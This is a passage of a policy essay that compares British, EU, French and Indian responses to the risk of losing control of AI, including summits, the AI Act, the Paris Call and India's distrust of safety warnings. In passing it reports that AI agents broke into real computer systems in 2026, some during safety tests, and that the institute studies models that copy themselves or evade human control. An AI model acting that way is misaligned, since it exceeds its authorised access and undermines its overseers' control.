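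The Future of Humanity Institute was founded five years before DeepMind, so the laboratory did not create Britain's safety community. Canada's universities trained many of the leading AI researchers, but the country has fewer effective altruists per head than Britain and no company comparable to DeepMind. Its government founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, a year after Britain. This suggests that strong universities are not enough to make a government move first, but the comparison can't show whether the safety community or DeepMind made the difference in Britain.

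Events since the 2024 election suggest that access to ministers can spread optimism as easily as alarm. Keir Starmer's Labour Party won in July, having promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Dunn reports that when Hassabis spoke to the new cabinet in November, he presented AI as a way to bring economic growth and a more productive state. Case remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers who were struggling with their jobs. A year earlier, Sunak had consulted Hassabis about existential risk.

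In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Fortune (2025) reports that the government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security. Days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before the United States made a similar change. He said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the shift in British policy a sharp turn.

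The safety community remained in Britain. Oxford's institute had closed, but London still had more survey respondents than any other city. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. DeepMind and the universities also remained. Neither the community nor its possible common causes can therefore explain why ministers changed their tone. The new governing party, its need for economic growth and Trump's return to office fit the timing better.

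The institute's work changed less than the language used to describe it. After the renaming, it continued to study whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, and how to supervise models that might not do what people want. The safety community's most lasting effect may have been to help build an organisation that could survive a change of government and a loss of political interest.

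### The warnings return

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, during a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. One of these incidents happened during the institute's own tests. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that good existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham that month to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that a ban was the wrong approach.

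Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) considered this an overstatement. If developers copy material without permission, its owners can sue them, but the law does not forbid them to train models. In October, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to legislate "wherever necessary".

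Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of the laboratories. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November. Henry de Zoete, who had arranged the laboratories' briefing for Sunak's government, is now the institute's director and signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

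Burnham's warning about loss of control is the best-documented case of the institute influencing a prime minister. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. That is an increase from about 2.8-fold growth a year to more than fivefold. The figures measure hacking skill, so they support a warning about loss of control only if that skill would also help an AI escape supervision.

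Burnham had other reasons to speak. Hackers, apparently using AI, had just attacked the department that pays pensions and benefits, and Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency. He may have asked the institute to publish its letter because he had already decided to make AI a priority.

The latest budget from Burnham's government provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A government worried only about hackers would also have funded most of this. Burnham asked the laboratories to be transparent and to work with the institute, and the bill he promised to pass covers the cyber security of essential services and data centres. More than two years after Labour's election promise, Britain still has no law requiring frontier laboratories to submit their models for testing.

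## The European Union and France: precaution and industrial ambition

Britain has no law on frontier models, but the European Union has had one since 2024. Many people take this law, the AI Act, as a sign that Europeans fear AI more than Americans do. The usual explanation is regulatory tradition, in which Europe supposedly acts on dangers before they are proved while America waits for proof. France is the best place to test this explanation because it has the precautionary principle in its constitution and is also home to Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of large language models. France should be strict about frontier AI if tradition decides policy, but lenient if industrial interest does.

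### Two rules for acting without proof

The standard statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Maastricht Treaty, signed the same year, made the principle a basis of European environmental policy, and the EU's courts and the European Commission later extended it to food and health, with limits. The Commission's 2000 guidelines require measures to be proportionate and open to revision as evidence comes in. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite unsettled science, but ruled that a purely hypothetical risk would not have been enough. Loss of control over AI, which Uuk and colleagues graded "weakly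 plausible", may barely meet that standard.

Max More, a philosopher and advocate of using technology to enhance humans, wrote the proactionary principle in reply to the precautionary principle. The Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction and requires regulators to count the opportunities it would destroy. Econlib (2007) sees this as an application of opportunity cost, since progress that never happens is as real a loss as visible damage.

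The difference is easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and a regulator could hold it back for six months of tests. The delay would cost society €10 billion in lost benefits. A disaster would cost €1,000 billion, and the tests would prevent half of all such disasters. If p is the probability of a disaster without the tests, the delay is worthwhile when

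p × 0.5 × €1,000 billion > €10 billion

which means when p is above 2%. But nobody knows p. Some experts say 0.1% and others 10%, so the tests could be worth anything from €0.5 billion to €50 billion.

A precautionary regulator would probably order the tests, because the damage would be serious and some credible estimates are above 2%. A regulator following More's principle would first have to show that p is above 2%, which it can't do, so the company releases the model. Both regulators would order the tests if every expert put p at 5%, and neither would if every expert put it at 0.1%. The choice of principle matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do for loss of control. It also matters less when tests are cheap, since equally effective tests costing €100 million would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.02%.

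Neither principle is as clear-cut as its supporters suggest. More's proactionary principle gives priority to immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible harm over temporary harm. A permanent loss of control ranks low on the first two standards and high on the third. A very strict version of the precautionary principle could forbid delaying a model as well as releasing it, if the model might have helped to stop a pandemic.

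Holbrook and Briggle (2013) add in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before acting is likely to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that profits from a technology has less reason to wait than the neighbours who would live with its pollution. Governments may likewise choose between the precautionary and proactionary principles based on whether the companies at risk are domestic.

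### Is Europe more precautionary than America?

David Vogel, an American political scientist, argues that the difference in regulation between Europe and America is real but recent. According to The Regulatory Review, American standards were usually stricter between 1960 and 1990, for example on pesticides, car emissions, new drugs and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since about 1990 European rules have more often been stricter, most famously on genetically modified food and hormones in beef. Vogel attributes the change largely to politics. Failures such as the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s made Europeans demand tougher rules, while Republicans in the United States turned against new regulation. If he is right, it is misleading to call European precaution a tradition, because the pattern reversed within a few years.

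Vogel studied prominent disputes, which may not be typical. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead used a random sample of 100 risks, drawn from 2,878 risks to health, safety and the environment in published lists, most of them academic. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whose rules were stricter, then agreed on a score of +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, or 0 if the rules were equally strict or impossible to rank. The table shows how relative strictness changed across the 100 risks.

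| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

Averaged over all the risks and years, the score was close to zero, though Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990. When Hammitt and colleagues gave more weight to the scores they were surer of, the average moved 0.06 points towards Europe between the first five years and the last five. That is equivalent to three risks out of 100 switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The split between 21 shifts towards Europe and 14 towards America could easily be luck, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time if both directions were equally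 likely.

The method is biased towards finding no difference. For 12 of the 33 risks in the top row, the researchers found no information on regulation and scored a tie. They also gave every risk the same weight, so a lax rule on a rare sports injury could cancel out a strict one on nuclear power, and they compared laws as written, not as enforced. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that Europeans are cautious about everything. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) call that idea largely a stereotype in *The Reality of Precaution*, their summary of a later book from the same research project. Both sides of the Atlantic apply precaution to some risks and not others.

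The disputes Vogel studied are probably the better guide to AI, because AI is a prominent danger, not a randomly chosen one. But the random sample is a reason not to infer Europe's policy on AI from its policy on beef. The timing of events in 2023 doesn't suggest unusual European foresight either. In October, President Biden's executive order mentioned AI evading human control. Britain held its Bletchley summit in November, and the EU agreed on its rules for the most capable models only in December.

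### The AI Act and loss of control

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law, like those for toys, lifts and medical devices. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks, keep records and make sure a person could interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Members of the European Parliament pressed for such rules after ChatGPT appeared.

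The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Loss of control appears in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, but not in the binding articles. The relevant recital lists problems controlling models that do not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves. It credits "international approaches" with identifying these dangers, so European lawmakers seem to have taken them from a debate already under way elsewhere.

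The code of practice of July 2025 is much more explicit. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the safety chapter must assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance how much risk they would accept. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who has warned for years about losing control of AI, chaired the group on technical measures. People close to the AI safety community therefore had considerable influence on the most detailed European rules on loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused.

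The Act's design fits a habit of product regulation better than a fear of uncontrolled AI. Product laws mostly apply once something goes on sale, but a model could escape its developer's control in the laboratory months earlier. The Act largely exempts research and testing before sale, and it exempts military systems completely. Signatories to the code are asked to assess risks during development, which fills part of the gap. But legislators whose main worry was loss of control would probably not have started with recruitment software and exempted military systems.

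Since 2025 the EU has loosened some of its rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would drop a planned law on liability for harm from AI, and in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and eases requirements for some kinds of business. It also postpones the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply six days after it took effect. According to Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

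These delays are weak evidence that Europe has become less afraid of losing control of AI, because they concern other dangers. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises those models. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The EU was thus easing the burden on ordinary business software while tightening rules on abuses that had outraged the public, as Vogel's account would predict.

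The frontier rules, like the audit law in Illinois, are limited as evidence of what leaders believe, because most of the companies that bear the cost are elsewhere, in this case in the United States. The rules still create a diplomatic risk for Europe, since President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital laws hurt American companies. In France, the rules also impose costs on a domestic AI company, Mistral.

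### France opposes rules for foundation models

France's constitution has included the precautionary principle since 2005, in a charter that requires public authorities to act against environmental damage that is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible. The charter does not cover AI, but if French officials were precautionary in general, they would probably have favoured strict rules on the most capable models.

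In November 2023, with the AI Act almost finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. They preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They were trying to exempt frontier AI from a precautionary system, which is strong evidence against regulatory tradition as an explanation of French policy.

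Mistral was then about seven months old, and its founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta. Germany had a comparable company, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in Mistral and advised it, campaigned publicly against the rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should remain a law on product safety. He thought a model was more like a programming language than a product, so regulators should check what people build with it. Mistral was thus using Europe's habit of regulating products to argue against regulating frontier models.

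The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but set the threshold far above any model Mistral had released, and spared many open models some of the paperwork. President Emmanuel Macron still complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. France accepted the Act in February 2024.

Some influential French researchers also thought the danger was imaginary. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that language models understood too little of the physical world to take over, and that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. He also expected engineers to build safe goals into better systems before using them widely. Mensch told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about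 creating God, and that he didn't believe in God.

LeCun's point about domination addresses the danger shown in films, but a system can cause trouble without seeking power. When Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, they were pursuing their assigned tasks. LeCun's argument about future engineering is harder to test because it depends on systems that nobody has built.

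LeCun, Mensch and O all sat on the commission that advised the French government on AI. In its March 2024 report, the commission recommended about €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. In Britain, people with access to ministers had helped put loss of control on the agenda. In France, several people with similar access doubted the danger, and some also had money or careers at stake. Their doubts may still have been sincere. LeCun's employer benefited from his position on open models, but he had been making similar arguments for years.

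In Public First's poll, the French were at least as pessimistic about AI as the British and Germans, so public attitudes can't explain why the French government was more relaxed about frontier models than most other EU governments.

### The Paris summit of 2025

In February 2025 Macron hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit and named it the AI Action Summit. He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, and promised simpler rules. Although Bengio's international panel had published its first full safety report less than two weeks before, the summit's declaration dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and the environment, and barely covered loss of control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the event a missed opportunity.

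In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and worries about safety. He warned that excessive rules could kill a growing industry, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Macron disagreed about the need for international rules, but both men presented AI mainly as an opportunity that regulators might waste.

About 60 countries signed the declaration, including China and India, while the United States and Britain refused. The signatures are weak evidence of which governments feared losing control of AI. Britain's institute was still testing models for that danger, and the declaration was mild enough for other governments to sign.

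French policy stayed on this course through 2025. In November Macron's government joined Germany in asking for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day.

### The Paris Call of 2026

The American export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, also cut off users in Europe. A week later, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, Macron called on Europeans to prefer European technology and to develop alternatives to American and Chinese systems, according to *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026). He worried that Europeans would become consumers of technology made by others. Dependence on foreign AI is a different danger from loss of control, and building more powerful models at home to reduce that dependence could make loss of control more likely.

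On 21 September more than 20 leaders demanded compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Their statement, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and entering real computer systems. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and German chancellor Friedrich Merz signed it, but France did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that not signing does not necessarily mean opposition, and notes that Britain and Japan had not signed either.

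Germany's signature fits the industrial explanation, since in 2024 Aleph Alpha had given up competing to build the largest language models, while Mistral was still trying. Canada is a counterexample, because its prime minister signed even though the country has its own developer of large models, Cohere.

Three weeks later Macron devoted a whole meeting of France's defence council to AI. In *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, Loupia (2026) points out that the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, had still not debated a cybersecurity law in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. Unlike the meeting, the law would impose security duties on French companies.

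On 9 November, Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to misuse and loss of control. The text also cites the September appeal, which France had not signed, as part of the groundwork. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries, and a later list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has nine, with Britain and Japan among the additions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

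The Paris Call goes further than ordinary product law in one respect, because developers promise to have ways of shutting their models down even during training and internal use, before there is any product to sell. Mistral signed it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Other parts of the declaration are easy for Mistral to accept. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open models that other people have downloaded. Mistral has released many open models. The signatories acknowledge the danger of users removing safeguards, but want to address it while keeping the benefits of open models. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

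France was soon promoting AI development again. On 2 December it joined six other EU countries and the Commission in launching a European AI laboratory that will combine public computing power with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). That evening Macron's office published a second "Paris call", this time for European industrial leadership. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he also asked for more public and private money for AI.

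### Tradition, industry or new evidence?

Regulatory tradition explains why the EU's law resembles product safety law, but not why the French government fought binding rules in 2023 and promoted shutdown mechanisms in 2026, since France's constitution was the same in both years.

New evidence better explains the change in 2026. Models had broken into real systems that year, and leaders of countries with very different industries and traditions began to talk about control within a few months of each other. But France did not join the call for compulsory testing in September, then hosted a milder declaration in November, and the public evidence was the same both times. Macron may have learned something from his defence council, or he may have preferred an initiative named after Paris.

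Industrial interest best explains the resistance in 2023, the investment summit, the request for delay, the soft wording on open models and the new laboratory. It doesn't explain why France mentioned loss of control at all, since Mistral had no obvious need for that. Most likely, the incidents of 2026 made French officials more willing to talk about the danger, but Mistral and the wish for a European competitor still limited the measures they would require. France has not yet accepted a costly measure against loss of control beyond the EU rules it tried to weaken. A clearer test would come if the AI Office ordered Mistral to hold back a model, because the French government would then have to defend either the rules or the company.

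## India: safety warnings suspected of protecting the leaders' advantage

India is much further behind the American laboratories than France, which has one company with some hope of catching up. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) puts India's stock of AI chips at 38,000 in late 2025, compared with 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China. When the leading countries say that AI has become too dangerous to develop freely, the countries behind them have reason to be suspicious, because if everyone stopped today, the United States would still have the best models and Indians would still be its customers.

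### Kicking away the ladder

The German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of something similar in 1841. He wrote that Britain had built up its industries behind tariffs and was now preaching free trade to countries that had not yet done so, like a climber who kicks away the ladder. The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang revived the phrase in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He argued that rich countries had protected their own young industries for decades and were using trade rules and loan conditions to deny poorer ones the same methods. Chinese officials now make this charge about AI too.

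Free trade almost certainly suited Britain, but economists still argue about whether it would have harmed Germany. Similarly, a warning about AI can suit American companies and also be correct.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives Indians a more recent example than tariffs. In force since 1970, it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967, and requires every other member to go without. In return the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate on disarmament, but the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. India refused to join. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also refused, as did France and China at first, and describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier". In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister,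 called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the countries that sold nuclear technology agreed to restrict their exports. India got an exemption from their rules only in 2008. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer as powerful as the one it had asked for, and Indian engineers built their own. Export limits became an issue again in January 2025, when the Biden administration capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, explained in Lokmat Times' *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* that India was unhappy with its place in that scheme. The Trump administration has since dropped the scheme.

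In the nuclear dispute, India never claimed that the weapons were harmless. In 1988 its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, asked the United Nations to abolish all of them by 2010. His complaint was about who had to give them up. The nuclear precedent therefore gives Indians reason to distrust the remedies that leading countries propose for AI, but not to think the danger is invented.

Some Indian strategists, however, think that holding out in those years deprived the country of decades of technology, and that it should instead work closely with the United States on AI. *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026), a column that compares AI with India's early nuclear diplomacy, finds in both a tension between hopes for collective solutions and the need to protect national interests.

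### The New Delhi summit

India co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit with France and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South, broadly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The organisers arranged it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars, which included skills, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as broadening the focus from frontier risks to AI's effect on development.

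India signed a declaration at Bletchley that mentioned unintended problems of control, but the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not mention them. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Its closest reference to the subject is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

A draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the final paragraph on security word for word, so any bargaining over it must have happened earlier.

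The mild wording helped India collect signatures. The published list has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The signatories include China, Russia and Iran, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. A text acceptable to all of these governments was unlikely to include much about a disputed danger, especially when American officials disliked the word "safety". The lack of such discussion is therefore weak evidence of what Indian officials believe.

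The Indian government's own guidelines on AI are better evidence of what its officials knew. The government published them in November 2025, three months before the summit. According to Waslekar and colleagues, they list "out of control" systems and threats to national security among the risks to manage, so officials evidently knew about the danger. But Waslekar and colleagues also urge the government to work out how to implement those provisions, and India has not accepted a burdensome measure against loss of control.

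Some Indians saw the change of subject as the summit's achievement. Singh (2026), of Carnegie India, writes that it established development outcomes as a legitimate basis for global cooperation on AI, "not secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety".

### Two meanings of "kill switch"

AI safety researchers use "kill switch" to mean a way of stopping a dangerous machine, but in India in June 2026, after the export order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, the term meant Washington's power to stop Indians from using American AI. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter at a meeting in Washington later that month and received what he called an assurance that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). He said the Americans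 were concerned about how people might use the models, and he did not accuse them of protecting their lead.

Indian companies were blunter. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, which builds Indian language models, had already warned of "technological colonisation", and according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the American order lent weight to his warning. The warning also suits Raghavan's business, since Sarvam gains if Indian customers turn away from American models.

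Like those who want India to build its own frontier model, Yadav (2026) argues in *The fable lesson* that governments can now switch powerful AI on or off. But he thinks India lacks the computing power and chip industry to compete, and would rather it use the size of its market as a bargaining tool. He cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19% of Americans.

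The government has been moving towards self-reliance. After the June order, it began planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. By November, it was considering asking defence and aerospace firms to avoid foreign frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026).

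Waslekar and colleagues write that AI investors in the United States and China worry about the loss of human sovereignty, while policymakers in India worry about the loss of national sovereignty. Many of those investors seem to worry mainly about losing to each other, but the distinction explains how an Indian official can be anxious about who controls AI and hardly think about AI escaping human control.

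### False, unfair or less urgent?

People who object to how much attention loss of control receives may mean that the danger is not real, that it is real but the proposed remedy is unfair, or that other harms matter more now. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

Outright denial of the danger is the hardest position to find. Waslekar and colleagues attribute the closest argument to some Indian commentators, who say that humanity learned to manage every technology from fire to nuclear energy and will manage AI too. Waslekar and colleagues reply that rich countries still can't contain large wildfires, and they point to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Other critics call the danger "theoretical" or "speculative", which questions the evidence but allows that the danger could be real.

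People who take the danger seriously often complain of unfairness. When Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, asked about a possible Indian safety institute, some officials and industry representatives wondered whether India was considering one only because "the 'West' wants it". Others wanted an institute so that rich countries would not write the rules alone. India later set one up as a network of existing institutions. Complaints about exclusion are reasonable, since the Kubernein Initiative (2025) reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main AI initiatives outside the United Nations, while seven rich countries took part in them.

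Some of the most alarmed Indian writing comes from the security establishment, which wants India to help make the rules. MP-IDSA's *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, a brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, compares advanced AI to a weapon in the Mahabharata, an ancient Indian epic, that a warrior fires in anger and then can't call back. The brief proposes an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering and inspects countries' compliance, with India taking the lead. Pankaj Saran, a retired ambassador who wrote the foreword to *India's AI Gambit*, asks for a "level playing field" and, in the same paragraph, for safe development.

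*Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds that scarce resources, fragmented institutions and dependence on foreign technology firms hinder cooperation in Latin America. It recommends starting with incident reporting and a shared list of risks, because neither requires a country to hand over secrets or computing power. Governments that are behind in AI evidently do not always dismiss extreme risks. Waslekar and colleagues name Brazil and South Africa, along with China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, among the countries that have proposed frameworks for governing such risks.

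The claim about urgency has the most supporters, though they do not all want the same thing. In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew abroad, Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reported that sources in India's IT ministry saw no reason for the country to slow down, though they said the government was concerned about safety. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered the spread of AI and its consequences a more immediate concern for a country that is not advancing the frontier. *India's AI Advantage*, a summary of an interview with Chaudhuri, gives the example of 16 million farmers who already get crop advice from AI.

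Civil society groups rank the dangers in a similar order but want more regulation. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) reports the criticism that talk of existential risk distracts from the need to regulate harms to privacy, fairness and transparency. India's wish to catch up can't explain this view, since the rules these critics want would burden Indian companies and officials.

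African researchers often make a related point about measurement. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, who is helping to draft Kenya's AI policy, argues that the global safety agenda is increasingly "measuring one category of risk while overlooking others". In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Ireri, Abungu and colleagues apply the criticism to tests for severe harm. They argue that developers mostly design and check these tests in Western settings, so the tests may miss ways a model could do great damage where infrastructure and money are short.

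The strength of the urgency argument depends on how scarce attention is and how soon the danger might arrive. A large ministry can study fraud and runaway AI at once, but many governments have hardly anyone to study either. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It makes sense for a country with three AI specialists to put present harms first if loss of control is thirty years away, but if it could happen within five, the country is betting that others will deal with it.

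### When distrust is reasonable

A little probability shows why an official in New Delhi might hear a warning and remain unmoved without being stubborn. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose the official begins with a 10% belief that the danger is real. If it is real, the leading laboratories will issue a warning 90% of the time. If it isn't, they will still do so 60% of the time, because warnings attract publicity and investors and may lead to rules that hamper rivals. After hearing one, the official should believe

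P(real | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

The warning has barely changed anything, because the official expected to hear it in either case. Now suppose that a laboratory or its government takes a costly measure, and would do so 50% of the time if the danger were real but only 5% of the time if it weren't. Then

P(real | costly measure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

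The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 imaginary cases, of which 100 involve a real danger. Its last two rows assume that leaders who warn are as likely to act as leaders who don't, both when the danger is real and when it isn't.

| What the official observes | Cases with a real danger | Cases without one | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90 | 540 | 14% |
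| A costly measure | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| A warning and a costly measure | 45 | 27 | 63% |
| A warning but no costly measure | 45 | 513 | 8% |

In the last row, the official ends up less worried than before the warnings. People who warn of disaster but carry on as usual can therefore do their cause some harm.

However, even a frightened laboratory may carry on because it expects its competitors to do so whatever it decides. If a real danger would lead to a costly measure only 10% of the time, the absence of one is weak evidence against the danger, and a warning without one again leaves the official's estimate at about 14%.

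To persuade a sceptic in a country that is behind, a safety measure would have to burden the leader. A worldwide freeze would instead preserve the leader's advantage, much as the 1967 cut-off did for the nuclear powers. A leading laboratory could hold back a model it was ready to sell, stop using it internally, and let inspectors from countries such as India confirm both. The American government could cap its own companies' training runs while letting others catch up to the cap.

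The events of 2026 fall short of this. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, but selected companies still got the model, and the danger in question was hacking. The June export order also cost Anthropic money, but it was aimed at foreigners, and from New Delhi it looked very much like losing a way to catch up.

### Motives and truth

Even after this discounting, the official's estimate is still 14%. A warning given from a bad motive is poor evidence but may still be true, so it makes sense to look for other witnesses. Suppose a scientist with nothing to gain would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. That scientist's warning would raise the official's initial estimate of 10% to 40%.

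Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals raised a similar suspicion in the 1980s. Some European officials suspected that the United States wanted the limits because American companies had substitutes ready to sell. Whatever the motive, the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. India stayed out of the 1987 treaty, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage and that poor countries would have to buy the substitutes from them. It joined in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to a fund to help with the cost. The fund made the remedy fairer without anyone having to settle what American companies had hoped to gain.

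People who doubt the warnings can have self-interested motives too, but there is less evidence than the theory suggests that India dismisses the danger because it wants to catch up. Indian officials mostly give the danger a low priority without denying it, and a government that wants growth and has many other problems might do that even if it were not behind. Public opinion would not prevent the government from taking the danger more seriously, since young Indians are as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious. India's self-interest is clearest in its spending and diplomacy, which go towards securing access to AI.

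### Reasons of their own

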